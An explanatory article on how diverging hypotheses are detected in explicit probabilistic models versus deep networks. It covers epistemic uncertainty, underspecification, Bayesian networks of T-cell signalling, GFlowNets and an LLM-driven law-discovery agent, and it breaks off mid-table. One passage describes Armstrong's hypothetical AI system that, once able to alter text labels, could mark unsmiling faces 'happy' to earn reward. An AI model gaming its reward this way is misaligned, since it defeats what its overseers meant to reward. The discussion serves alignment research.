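# Detecting Diverging Hypotheses in Explicit Probabilistic Models and in Deep Networks

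## Hypotheses that fit the same evidence and then diverge

Any finite body of evidence fits more than one explanation. In statistics and machine learning, an explanation is a hypothesis, meaning a rule or model that assigns probabilities to observations and therefore makes predictions in new situations. Two hypotheses diverge when they agree on everything seen so far but give different predictions for the next case. The harm this causes depends largely on whether anyone notices the divergence before acting on one of the predictions.

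Diverging hypotheses are easier to notice in an explicit probabilistic model than in a neural network. An explicit model has its hypotheses and variables written down separately, so a person or a program can apply each hypothesis to the same case and compare the results. A neural network stores what it has learned in many numbers and usually gives one answer. That answer doesn't show whether other rules would have fit the training examples equally well.

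### Red cubes and blue eggs

Suppose a learner has to sort objects into "rubes" and "bleggs". The names come from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the AI alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong later reused them to study how concepts break down. In training, every rube is a red cube and every blegg is a blue egg. The learner is then given a blue cube, which has the color of a blegg and the shape of a rube.

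At least two hypotheses fit the training objects. Under the colour hypothesis, red things are rubes and blue things are bleggs. Under the shape hypothesis, cubes are rubes and eggs are bleggs. Suppose each hypothesis allows for the occasional wrong label by giving its predicted label a probability of 0.98. For the blue cube, that label is "blegg" under the colour hypothesis and "rube" under the shape hypothesis.

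Bayes' rule determines how far the training objects should move a learner towards the colour or the shape hypothesis. The learner starts from a prior, the probability of each hypothesis before any evidence, here 0.5 each. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it assigned to the observed evidence. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood and rescaling the results to add up to one gives the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis after the evidence. For a hundred training objects with the expected labels, both hypotheses have a likelihood of 0.98 to the hundredth power, about 0.13. Because the likelihoods are equal, the posterior stays at 0.5 each, and a million more red cubes and blue eggs would not change it.

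Which rule holds is a latent variable, meaning that the learner can't observe it directly and has to infer it from the data. Explicit models represent such a variable separately.

A Bayesian network does this with a diagram in which variables are points joined by arrows. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. For the objects, arrows could run from "rule", "colour" and "shape" to "label", and the table for "label" would contain the probabilities 0.98 and 0.02.

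A probabilistic program makes random choices as it runs. For example, it might draw a rule, draw some objects, and then label them. An inference algorithm works backwards from the observed labels to the choices that probably produced them. Since those choices can include the form of the rule, one program can cover a very large family of hypotheses.

### Computing the disagreement

With both hypotheses written down, the learner can average their predictions, weighting each by its hypothesis's posterior probability. This average is called the posterior predictive. For the blue cube, the probability of "rube" is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.5.

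A prediction of 0.5 is as uncertain as a prediction between two options can be. The usual measure is entropy, in bits, which for an event of probability p is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The posterior predictive for the blue cube is 50/50, so its entropy is also 1 bit. Each hypothesis by itself is much less uncertain, since h(0.02) and h(0.98) are both about 0.14 bits, and so is their average. Subtracting that average from the total leaves about 0.86 bits, which measures how much the hypotheses disagree. This is the mutual information between hypothesis and outcome, meaning how much the learner would find out about one by being told the other.

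Two more objects, an ordinary red cube and an object in the dark, show why the subtraction matters. Neither the colour nor the shape of the object in the dark is visible, so both hypotheses can only give "rube" an even chance.

| Object | "Rube" on the colour hypothesis | "Rube" on the shape hypothesis | Posterior predictive | Entropy of the prediction (bits) | Average entropy of the hypotheses (bits) | Disagreement (bits) |
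|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Blue cube | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Object in the dark | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The blue cube and the object in the dark get the same prediction with the same entropy, but for different reasons. In the dark, the outcome itself is uncertain, and knowing the true rule would not help. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, or noise. With the blue cube, nearly all of the uncertainty is about which hypothesis is right, which is called epistemic uncertainty.

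The formula has a practical origin in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, where Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) wanted a learner to pick the example whose label would teach it most about the hypotheses. Calculating this directly means working out a new posterior for every possible label of every candidate. They pointed out that the expected gain equals the mutual information, which needs only the current posterior and the predictions. The two quantities match for the blue cube. The learner's uncertainty about the rule is 1 bit before the label arrives. Whichever label arrives, one rule then has a posterior of 0.98 and 0.14 bits of uncertainty are left, a gain of 0.86 bits. A learner that used only the entropy of the prediction would ask about objects in the dark just as readily, a fault that Houlsby and colleagues criticise in an older method. *Galaxy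 Zoo* (2019), which used the same measure to choose galaxy images for people to label, describes what it picks out as "confident disagreement between possible models".

However, a label reduces the disagreement only if it comes from where the hypotheses diverge. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) studied a problem with the same structure as the blue cube. A hidden fair coin determines the labelling rule in one region, and each label there breaks the rule with probability ε. All the training data come from another region, where the coin has no effect. Young proved that the disagreement in the first region is 1 − h(ε) bits however large the training set is. With ε at 0.02, that is again 0.86 bits. Labels from the first region shrink the disagreement geometrically. In the objects example, one labelled blue cube reduces the expected disagreement about the next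 one from 0.86 bits to about 0.10.

This conflicts with a common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove, because more data of the same kind removes none of it. Adding rare cases that distinguish the hypotheses also helps little when the sample is small. If one training object in ten thousand were a blue cube, Young's bounds imply that the learner would learn almost nothing about the rule from a few hundred objects.

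The split between noise and disagreement also depends on which hypotheses and features a model includes. Because the same variation can count as either, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) call the split a modelling convention in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*. If a model with no feature for shape is shown many blue objects and some turn out to be rubes, the variation would count as noise. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) lists further doubts about whether the subtraction separates the two cleanly. The subtraction is reliable enough for two hypotheses and one blue cube, but the doubts matter more when the hypotheses are samples from an approximate posterior over millions of parameters.

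### A network that has learned one rule

A neural network is a mathematical function built from layers of simple arithmetic units. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, none of which is labelled "colour" or "shape". Training runs examples through the network and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce its error.

Suppose training on the red cubes and blue eggs produces a network that follows only shape. It outputs "rube" with 98% probability for both the blue cube and a red cube. From these outputs alone, a user could not tell that the color and shape rules agree on the red cube but disagree on the blue one.

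The disagreement calculation gives zero for every input on this network, because with a single hypothesis the average prediction and the individual prediction are the same. Gillis and Trappenberg note that a single deterministic network has neither several trained members to compare nor a posterior to sample from. An ordinary test would not expose the gap either, because the network is right on 98% of fresh red cubes and blue eggs, exactly matching its stated confidence.

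A more cautious network might output 50% for the blue cube, matching the posterior predictive. That is better, but the network would also output 50% for the object in the dark, so this output alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

A single network can also be used to detect inputs that are out of distribution, meaning they come from conditions that differ from those of the training data. The blue cube is one, even though blue things and cubes are both familiar. Some methods measure how far an input lies from the training examples in the network's internal features, and Gillis and Trappenberg rate several of them among the best at spotting inputs of this sort. But hypotheses don't always diverge on a new input. A red cube of twice the usual size is new, and both rules label it a rube. A novelty detector would flag both the big red cube and the blue one, without showing that the rules give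 different labels only for the blue one.

The shape-only network and its 98% are hypothetical, and real networks tend to follow colour instead. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained three types of network on images in which features such as colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the networks on images that separated the features. The networks relied on colour far more than on any other feature, and two of the three types followed it almost always, doing no better than chance when scored on anything else. The ranking of features barely changed across ten random starting points. The researchers had to train on images where the features no longer coincided to get networks that followed a lower-ranked feature.

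Their explanation is that many settings of the weights fit the ambiguous training set. Some of these settings implement the colour rule throughout and others the shape rule, but none can do both, because the two rules give different answers on the mixed objects. The colour settings take up far more of the space, so training is more likely to reach one of them. In this sense, the rival hypothesis exists for a neural network as a region of weights that training could have reached, but the finished network does not contain it.

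D'Amour, Heller and colleagues at Google gave this condition its standard name in machine learning in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training conditions. They compare it to a system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations, which has many solutions. A pipeline that selects only for performance under training conditions will return one of the many predictors that do well there, and arbitrary details such as the random seed (the number that sets the network's starting weights) can decide which one. Instructions can be underspecified in the same way as data. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), a study of financial forecasting, adds that equal error rates are a smaller problem than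 the data's failure to rule out different kinds of explanation.

In some cases the random seed determines which hypothesis a network learns, and the candidates are not always ones a human observer would have listed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than a thousand agents to find an object in a small maze. In one experiment, a hundred agents that differed only in their seed learned to reach a yellow line. When offered a red line or a yellow gem, most went for the gem, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. When offered a green line or a yellow gem, many went for the line, while others still went for the gem.

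Ramanauskas and Şimşek favour an explanation based on colour channels, with little role for shape. A screen makes yellow from red and green, and the agents receive these as separate channels. An agent that had learned to find yellow things through the green channel would head for a green line, and one that used the red channel would not. The evidence is decent but incomplete. In a follow-up with black backgrounds, an agent's choice between red and green lines accounted for a little over half of the variation in its apparent preference for colour or shape. Anyone who listed only "colour" and "shape" as candidate rules would have missed the distinction that mattered most, and so would an explicit model built from that list, because the disagreement calculation covers only the hypotheses someone has put in.

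### When the concept itself gives way

So far the blue cube has had a right answer, which one more label would reveal. But the people who use the word "rube" may never have decided whether they meant the colour or the shape, because until now they had no need to. In 2020 Armstrong proposed the name "model splintering" for this: a concept that was clear in one model becomes ambiguous in a richer model or a new setting. (Armstrong also gave it a formal definition, as a relation between a model and a refinement of that model.)

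In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview by the researcher Daniel Filan, Armstrong describes splintering as the breakdown of the concepts on which someone built a goal. In a trivial case, a car comes in a new colour and is obviously still a car. In a more drastic one, relativity forced physicists to rethink mass, though Armstrong thinks such changes in physics tend to leave one clear successor to the old concept. Temperature has at least two successors, the physicist's quantity and the feeling of a hot day, and the old concept doesn't determine which is the real one.

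In Armstrong's AI example, pictures of smiling faces have the word "happy" written on them, pictures of unsmiling faces have "sad", and an AI system gets its reward according to these labels. As long as expression and text always match, the reward gives no basis for distinguishing them. Once the system can change the text, it can produce unsmiling faces marked "happy", and the reward could extend to these pictures based on either the expression or the text. Armstrong proposes that the system should then generate several candidates for what is being rewarded, and researchers have since built methods that make networks produce such alternatives.

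The number of candidates is less obvious than the example suggests. Armstrong describes another task in which each picture shows the same digit twice, one above the other. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but there are hundreds, because every curve of every digit could be used to classify the training pictures. If many unlabelled pictures show a zero above a one, the top and bottom digits are the features that differ in practice. If instead the left halves of digits vary independently of the right halves, those are the features to track. Unlabelled data can thus narrow down which divergences matter before anyone supplies a label, though someone still has to choose between the remaining candidates.

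A check that reliably catches diverging hypotheses in time in one kind of model may be uninformative in another. In an explicit model, the disagreement between two hypotheses can be measured by subtracting one prediction from the other, provided that the right hypotheses are on the model's list. A deep network has no such list, so the alternatives have to come from somewhere else, perhaps from retraining the network, probing its internals or using a separate explicit model.

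The other question is whether named variables keep their meaning. A programmer can name a variable in a Bayesian network "rube". If the variable learns only from red cubes and blue eggs, it will respond identically to every training object whether it tracks colour or shape, and it will be called "rube" either way. A variable's grounding is its link to the thing in the world it is meant to represent. Naming a latent variable might keep its meaning fixed when colour and shape no longer occur together, or it might only move the ambiguity into the variable's grounding.

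## Rival graphs in a Bayesian network of cell signalling

In the rube and blegg example, a person wrote down both rules in advance. In scientific work, there are usually far too many hypotheses to write down by hand, so a program has to generate them. A much-studied example comes from immunology. T cells, a kind of white blood cell, react to outside signals through chains of proteins that activate or inhibit one another, often by attaching a phosphate group to a particular site on the next protein. Biologists took about two decades to work out which molecules act on which. Sachs, Perez and colleagues (2005), in *Causal Protein-Signaling Networks Derived from Multiparameter Single-Cell Data*, tried to recover these connections by learning a Bayesian network from measurements.

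They measured eleven molecules (nine proteins and two lipids) in 5,400 cells under nine conditions, using a flow cytometer, which measures one cell at a time. Some conditions only stimulated the cells in a general way. Most also included a chemical meant to activate or inhibit one molecule, such as a compound that blocks the protein Mek. In each hypothesis, an arrow from one molecule to another means that the first acts on the second.

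### Two graphs, one set of observations

A Bayesian network splits the joint probability of all its variables into one factor per variable:

P(X₁, …, X_d) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(X_d | parents of X_d).

The parents of a variable are the variables with arrows into it. The arrows cannot form a loop, so each hypothesis is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG.

Suppose two molecules, X and Y, are each either active (1) or inactive (0), and each is active in half of the cells. Y is active in 90% of the cells where X is active and in 10% of the others. If X causes Y, the probability that both are active is P(X=1) × P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If Y causes X, it is P(Y=1) × P(X=1 | Y=1), which is also 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The probabilities of the other three combinations match too. Both graphs therefore give any set of passively observed cells the same likelihood, so if they start out equally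 probable, they remain so after the observations, as in the example of the red cubes and blue eggs.

Graphs that can produce the same distributions of passive data are Markov equivalent. With three variables, X→Y→Z, X←Y←Z and X←Y→Z are equivalent because each implies that X and Z are independent once Y is known. X→Y←Z is not equivalent to them, because it implies that X and Z are independent until Y is known. Passive data can therefore determine the direction of some arrows but not others.

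An experiment can break the tie. Setting X to 1 from outside removes the factor for X, along with any arrows into X, and leaves the rest of the model as it was. If X causes Y, then Y is still active 90% of the time. If Y causes X, forcing X does nothing to Y, which stays at 50%. The disagreement measure from the blue cube, with the two graphs equally probable, separates watching from intervening:

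| Question | If X causes Y | If Y causes X | Disagreement (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X happens to be 1. Is Y 1? | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| An experimenter sets X to 1. Is Y 1? | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| An experimenter sets Y to 1. Is X 1? | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.15 |

Suppose the experimenter sets X to 1 ten times and Y is 1 in nine of them. The likelihood is 0.9⁹ × 0.1, about 0.039, if X causes Y, and 0.5¹⁰, about 0.001, if Y causes X. This raises the posterior probability that X causes Y from 0.5 to about 0.975, or odds of about 40 to 1. Ten trials were needed because each is a fairly weak test (0.15 bits, against 0.86 for the blue cube). Anyone with the two graphs can fill in the table before running the experiment, and a program can use the table to choose what to test next.

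In *Exact Bayesian structure learning from uncertain interventions* (2007), Eaton and Murphy simulated the same situation with five variables. The true graph was one of four equivalent graphs. One of its arrows points the same way in three of the four, and passive data gave that arrow a posterior probability of about 0.75, as expected if the four graphs are equally probable. Enough interventions on one well-chosen variable identified the whole graph.

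### What the experiments recovered

The posterior probability of a graph G given the T-cell data D is proportional to P(G) × P(D | G), where P(D | G) is the likelihood averaged over all possible values of the probabilities inside the graph. The probability of an arrow is the sum of the posterior probabilities of the graphs that contain it.

Sachs and colleagues approximated this by averaging 500 high-scoring graphs and keeping the arrows that appeared in at least 85% of them. A later reanalysis, *Identifying significant edges in graphical models of molecular networks*, calls that cut-off arbitrary. Of the 17 arrows kept, 15 matched well-established connections, though one of these pointed the wrong way, and the other two had each been reported at least once before. Three established connections were missing, and the researchers suspected this was because of feedback loops, which a DAG can't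 contain.

They then repeated the analysis on 1,200 cells without the interventional data and found only ten connections, none with a direction. This is roughly what we would expect from the two-variable example.

The learned graph also passed a test on a new intervention, blocking the protein Erk, which none of the original chemicals had targeted directly. Erk correlates with both Akt and PKA, but in the graph Erk acts on Akt, while PKA acts on Erk, so blocking Erk should change Akt but not PKA. When the team blocked production of one form of Erk, Erk1, the phosphorylation of Akt fell sharply and the PKA reading showed no significant change. Blocking the other form, Erk2, did not affect Akt, so the graph's arrow from Erk to Akt was right only for Erk1.

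### Too many graphs to list

Two variables allow three DAGs, counting the one with no arrow, and five allow 29,281. For the eleven molecules, Mooij and Heskes (2013), in *Cyclic Causal Discovery from Continuous Equilibrium Data*, put the number at about 3.1 × 10²². No program can score them all one by one, so in practice the list of rivals includes only the graphs that a search visits.

The classical approach is Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that moves from graph to graph by adding, deleting or reversing an arrow. It accepts or rejects each move so that, in the long run, it visits every graph in proportion to its posterior probability, but a walk may never run long enough for this to happen. In *Being Bayesian About Network Structure* (2003), Friedman and Koller ran such walks on data from a test network of 37 variables. Different runs got stuck around different groups of good graphs,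 so some features of the graph had an estimated probability near 1 in one run and near 0 in another, and a single run would not have revealed the disagreement.

They fixed this by walking over orderings of the variables. In a fixed ordering, arrows may only run from earlier variables to later ones, so no choice of parents can create a loop, and each variable's parents can be chosen independently of the others'. The sum over many graphs then becomes a product of small sums, one per variable. Eleven variables have about 40 million orderings, far fewer than the number of graphs, and a small change in the ordering rarely lowers the score much. Runs from different starting points now agreed closely.

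This can give Markov equivalent graphs different prior probabilities. X→Y→Z fits one ordering and X←Y→Z fits two, so the second graph starts with twice the prior probability. Because the two graphs are equivalent, passive data cannot change that ratio, and it is not evidence about the direction of an arrow. Friedman and Koller reply that the usual priors over graphs are no better justified, which is fair, but ties between equivalent graphs still need checking against the prior.

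Their paper predates the T-cell data, but other researchers later applied a sampler over orderings to those data. Eaton and Murphy then used an exact method that sums over all orderings. It took 30 seconds on a laptop for eleven variables, but it becomes impractical beyond about twenty. Their graph had many more arrows than the one from the ordering sampler, and they suspected that the sampler had missed whole groups of good graphs. They also found several probable arrows that were missing from the average of 500 graphs. These could be false positives, or they could belong to rival graphs that the first search missed. The studies used different priors, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

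The exact method returns only the probabilities of single arrows, so it doesn't show which arrows occur together. Suppose three graphs are equally probable, and each contains a different two of the arrows X→Y, Y→Z and Z→X. Every arrow then has a probability of two thirds, but keeping all three gives a loop that none of the graphs contains. *Scalable Bayesian structure learning of directed acyclic graphs via Laplace approximation* (2026), a recent sampler, avoids such loops by adding the probable arrows in order and skipping any that would close one. Predicting the effects of an intervention usually requires whole graphs, because the effects travel along paths of several arrows.

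### A neural network that draws graphs

In *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to produce graphs. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, builds objects step by step, generating each one with probability proportional to its score. Here the score of a graph G given data D is P(G) × P(D | G), so the finished graphs are samples from the posterior. The network starts each graph with no arrows. At every step it either adds an arrow or stops, and a filter blocks any arrow that would close a loop.

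Training compares a graph G with a graph G′ that has one more arrow. With R for the score, the network's probabilities should satisfy

R(G′) × P(back to G | G′) × P(stop | G) = R(G) × P(add the arrow | G) × P(stop | G′).

The "back" probability can be fixed in advance, for instance by treating every arrow in G′ as equally likely to have been added last. For X and Y, suppose the empty graph scores 1 and the two one-arrow graphs score 2 each. The network should then stop at the empty graph 20% of the time and add each arrow 40% of the time. Both sides of the equation equal 0.4, and the network samples the two tied graphs equally often.

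The sampler builds each graph from scratch, so it can't get stuck near its last one, though it can still undersample graphs that rarely came up in training. Deleu and colleagues tested it on networks of five variables, where they could score all 29,281 graphs, and its arrow probabilities closely tracked the exact ones. On the T-cell data, its samples covered several equivalence classes and several graphs within a class, so a user could see the ties.

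Recovering the reference graph was harder. Each score below is the chance that a true arrow gets a higher probability than an absent one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | 853 cells from the first condition | 5,400 cells, with interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk over graphs | 0.508 | 0.665 |
| Gadget, a more recent random-walk sampler | 0.479 | not reported |
| GFlowNet | 0.541 | 0.700 |
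| Exact arrow probabilities | not reported | 0.816 |

The gap between 0.700 and 0.816 suggests that sampling still lowers the score, although a different prior may account for part of the gap. The first column is more surprising, because the GFlowNet's graphs differed from the reference by about 23 changes on average, while an empty graph would have differed by only 17, the number of arrows in the reference. Markov equivalence can't fully explain these results. A method that found every connection but couldn't determine their directions would still score about 0.9, because most pairs of molecules have no arrow between them. So either the data from these cells contain little information about the connections, or the models or the reference graph are wrong in some other way.

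Newer work has not removed the difficulty. *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters with a Single Generative Flow Network* (2023) extends the method to draw a graph together with its numerical parameters, both of which are needed to forecast the effects of an intervention. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) repeats the first column unchanged. The 2026 sampler, which is not a GFlowNet, used the same 853 cells, and its paper notes that methods of this type recover the connections better than their directions.

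### When the right graph is missing from the list

The reference graph is in doubt. Deleu and colleagues used the graph that the 2005 study inferred as the truth, with its reversed arrow and missing connections. *Linear Causal Discovery with Interventional Constraints* (2025) uses a version with 20 arrows, and *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) deletes one arrow to remove a loop. According to *Selecting valid adjustment sets with uncertain causal graphs* (2025), researchers disagree on whether three of the molecules have any arrows to the rest. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) calls the reference a "ground-truth proxy", a more careful description than most papers give.

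Mooij and Heskes found that the accepted graph also fits the measurements badly. In one of their comparisons, its negative log-evidence, where lower is better, was about 96,500, compared with 83,700 for the best loop-free graph they found and 80,400 when they allowed loops. Some advantage was guaranteed because they had searched for graphs with good scores, but the margin is large. One cause is that Raf acts on Mek in the accepted graph, yet the chemical that inhibits Mek also changed the level of Raf in the data. The arrow may need to point the other way, Mek may feed back on Raf, or the chemical may act on Raf directly.

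The last possibility undermines the experiment that distinguished X causing Y from Y causing X. If the chemical that sets X to 1 also activates Y, then nine successes out of ten are just as likely when Y causes X, and the 40 to 1 odds no longer hold. Eaton and Murphy inferred from the data what each chemical affected. They recovered the intended target for five of the six chemicals, but also found several unintended ones, mostly neighbours of the target. Their longer paper, *Belief net structure learning from uncertain interventions*, reports that learning the targets gave a better fit than assuming that each chemical affected only its intended target. *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (2016) reports that methods agree fairly well with one another on these data when they assume the intended targets are correct, and less well when they learn the targets. Some of the agreement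 in the literature may therefore come from the shared assumption about targets.

A hidden common cause is a bigger problem, because it adds rival graphs that the program never considers. Suppose an unmeasured molecule H is active in half of cells, and X and Y each match it in about 95% of cells, with no arrow between X and Y. X and Y then agree in 90% of cells, as before. Setting X to 1 leaves Y active in 50% of cells, as it would if Y caused X.

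Suppose the ten trials give five successes. A program that includes only the two original graphs will then favour "Y causes X" by about 165 to 1. It will predict that X equals 1 in 90% of trials when Y is set to 1, with a disagreement of less than 0.01 bits. If H is the true explanation, X will still equal 1 in only 50% of trials. Adding H with the same prior as the other two graphs brings the disagreement back to about 0.15 bits, enough to mark the experiment as worth running. If there is both a hidden cause and an arrow from X to Y, the passive data allow the probability that Y equals 1 when X is set to 1 to be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.95. Statisticians call a problem M-open when the true model may lie outside the set under consideration, and low disagreement is then weak evidence of safety.

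Something like this may have happened with the T cells. Eaton and Murphy found a probable arrow between Mek and the protein Jnk that the accepted map lacks, and suggested hidden variables as a possible reason. Some methods allow for hidden common causes, and the one in *Differentiable Cyclic Causal Discovery Under Unmeasured Confounders* (2025) also allows loops. Its graph was 18 changes away from a disputed 20-arrow reference, a small improvement on the 19 to 22 changes for three methods without these features.

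Even the measured variables don't match their names as closely as the diagram suggests. The "PKA" reading comes from an antibody that detects proteins PKA has modified. The "Raf" reading measures phosphorylation at one site on Raf, and Sachs and colleagues explain their arrow from PKC to Mek as an effect that runs through other sites on Raf. Mooij and Heskes point out a further problem with most of the targeted molecules, including Mek. The cytometer measures how much of the phosphorylated molecule is present, but the inhibitor changes how strongly the molecule acts on others. To handle this, the 2005 analysis replaced the measured value with "low" in the treated cells, and a later one split the variable in two. One variable can represent both amount and activity as long as they rise and fall together, but the inhibitor separates them, much as the blue cube separated colour from shape.

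## Rival programs in an automated search for scientific laws

Most of the programs that analysed the T-cell data chose among graphs of the same eleven molecules and could not add a twelfth. Kevin Murphy, who reanalysed those data with Eaton, has since built a system that adds new kinds of hypotheses as it runs. The system, described in *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026), uses a large language model to write candidate laws as short programs, some of which introduce hidden quantities, and Bayesian inference to weigh these laws against the data.

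The agent can run only a few experiments on an unknown simulated system, such as a chemical reaction, a diabetic patient or a nerve cell. It then has to predict the results of experiments it never ran.

### From candidate laws to the next experiment

Each hypothesis has three levels. The structure is the form of the law, including any hidden quantities, and the parameters are the numbers in it. The latent path is how the hidden quantities change during one experiment. For a nerve cell, the structure lists the kinds of ion channel in the membrane, the parameters include how well each kind conducts, and the latent path gives the voltage and the share of open channels at each moment. An enzyme reaction needs no latent path, because its law is a plain formula.

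The agent scores each structure m by its marginal likelihood, the same kind of average over parameters θ that scored the T-cell graphs:

P(data | m) = ∫ P(data | θ, m) P(θ | m) dθ.

The average penalises flexible laws, because a law that could have fit many other results must spread its probability over them. If there is a latent path, the agent also averages over possible paths by simulating many of them and favouring those that match the measurements.

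All this is slow, so the agent often uses a shortcut, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which needs only the best-fitting parameters:

BIC = N log(RSS/N) + C log N.

Here N is the number of measurements, RSS is the sum of squared errors after fitting, and C is the number of fitted parameters. Each law gets a weight proportional to exp(−BIC/2). With 15 measurements, one extra parameter divides a law's weight by about 3.9 (the square root of 15), while halving RSS multiplies it by about 181.

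These weights are rougher than the posterior probabilities of the two-variable graphs because the language model sets the allowed range of each parameter after seeing the data. Under the full marginal likelihood, narrowing a range tenfold around the best fit can raise a law's score almost tenfold without any new evidence. Murphy therefore treats the weights as approximate and tests the predictions instead.

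The weights then guide the choice of the next experiment. Ideally it would be the one with the highest mutual information between law and outcome, but that is expensive to compute when outcomes are continuous. The agent uses a simpler score for each possible experiment x:

V(x) = Σ w_m (μ_m(x) − μ̄(x))² / σ².

Here w_m is the weight of law m, μ_m(x) is the result it predicts, μ̄(x) is the weighted average prediction, and σ is the size of the measurement noise. Suppose two equally weighted laws predict rates of 2 and 4, and σ is 0.5. The average is 3, each prediction differs from it by 1, and V is 1²/0.5² = 4. If both laws predict 3, V is zero however noisy the measurement is.

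V can overstate how much information an experiment would provide. Murphy's formula, ½ log₂(1 + V), converts V to information and gives 1.16 bits for the two laws. The correct figure is about 0.9, and finding out which of two equally likely laws is true can yield at most 1 bit. The error does little harm when the agent only needs to rank experiments.

After each result, the agent refits its laws and runs a predictive check, which compares the measurements with the predictions of the highest-weighted law. If the median relative error is too large, the agent prompts the language model for new laws. In the enzyme task, the prompt lists the laws already tried, how badly each one fits, and which inputs the remaining errors are associated with. The language model only proposes laws, at the start and after a failed check, and ordinary numerical code does all the scoring.

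Using the median error keeps one bad measurement from triggering a search, but it can also hide a real failure. If a law fits fourteen measurements to within 1% and misses the fifteenth by 50%, the median error is still no more than 1%. Yet the fifteenth measurement may be the only one that separates the law from its rivals. Murphy concedes that the median can delay new proposals in such a case.

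Finally, the agent prunes its pool of laws. In the enzyme task it keeps at most 24, and it cuts the pool to six once one law has over 90% of the weight and a median error of 5% or less. Pruning saves computing time, but it may discard a law that later data would have favoured, and that law returns only if the language model proposes it again.

### Enzymes, glucose and neurons

The first benchmark is a set of 57 simulated enzyme reactions that *LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026) introduced to test a discovery system of the same name. Each hidden law gives a reaction rate as a function of seven inputs (four concentrations, the amount of enzyme, temperature and acidity). Murphy's agent starts with three measurements, nine textbook laws and up to twelve proposals from the language model, then chooses 22 more measurements. It passes if its typical error on new conditions,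 measured on a logarithmic scale, is below 0.05, or roughly 5% for fast reactions.

The agent passed in 78.4% of runs and LLM-AutoSciLab in 15.8%. The gap probably exaggerates the difference between the methods. Kabra and colleagues designed LLM-AutoSciLab for larger budgets, and in about a third of Murphy's runs it produced no usable law at one or more budgets, which counts as a failure. In their own tests, with noise-free measurements and a different language model, it recovered the correct formula for 35.1% of the reactions.

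Murphy's comparisons between versions of the agent are more informative. One version could use only the nine textbook laws, while another could also use the language model's proposals. After 15 measurements, the proposals raised the pass rate by 33 percentage points. The whole gain came from the 48 reactions whose laws were not on the textbook list, since both versions passed every run on the other nine. In a separate test on twelve reactions, choosing experiments by disagreement cut the squared error to about 31% of the error from random experiments.

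The glucose benchmark uses 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, from a simulator whose original version US regulators accepted in place of some animal trials. The agent receives noisy glucose and insulin readings over six hours. After two initial episodes, it picks four more from a menu of meals and insulin doses, then predicts how the same patient will respond to twelve new combinations. It begins with four simple models and can add hidden compartments. For one patient, it added a delay in how insulin spreads through the body and a lag in the glucose sensor. The agent's glucose forecasts were much better than those of every alternative, but simple linear methods predicted insulin just as well.

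In the third benchmark, each of six simulated neurons combines a standard spiking cell with one extra mechanism. Murphy chose the two initial stimuli so that most of the mechanisms would be hard to tell apart. The main sign of one mechanism, for instance, is that a second long pulse of current produces fewer spikes than the first. The agent picks eight more stimuli from a set of 90 and predicts features of the response, such as the number of spikes, for 24 new stimuli.

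Ion channels open and close at random, and modeling this randomness greatly reduced the agent's error. In one illustrated world, the error was 0.38 when the agent's models included the randomness and 7.41 when they did not, but these two versions also used different methods of inference. With the same method, including the randomness reduced the error over the whole run to between 20% and 30% of what it was otherwise.

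The deterministic models fail because channel noise can trigger spikes. In one example, a noise-free simulation fired once while the noisy cell fired about seven times. Murphy also compared two mechanisms, one of which was correct. In cells with fewer than about a thousand channels, a likelihood that ignored the noise strongly favoured the wrong one. Including the correct hypothesis is therefore not enough if the model assumes the wrong amount of noise.

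Murphy also gave the same language model the data and asked it to predict new outcomes directly, without writing down a law. The agent did better on all three benchmarks. But it also used a lot of numerical fitting and simulation, and Murphy cautions that the comparison did not give both methods the same amount of computing. On the glucose benchmark, the agent also had the advantage of four ready-made models of the body. The results therefore favour the whole system over direct prediction, but they don't prove that explicit laws are the reason.

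In the enzyme results, the language model predicted slightly better from experiments it had chosen itself than from those chosen by Murphy's agent. Experiments that distinguish between explicit laws may therefore not be the most useful examples for a neural network that predicts without stating a law.

### A power law that looked like a saturating one

In one of the enzyme worlds, called fractal kinetics, the true rate is k × E × Cᵅ, where E is the amount of enzyme and C is the concentration of the substance it acts on. Every doubling of C multiplies the rate by the same factor, and the rate never levels off. After 15 measurements the agent had settled on

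k × E × Cⁿ / (Kⁿ + Cⁿ),

which does level off once C is well above K. Its error was 0.115, more than twice the pass mark. LLM-AutoSciLab passed easily, with 0.018.

A saturating law can imitate a power law for a long stretch. In this made-up example, the true rate is √C and the agent's law is 10.5√C / (10 + √C):

| Concentration | True rate | Saturating law | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
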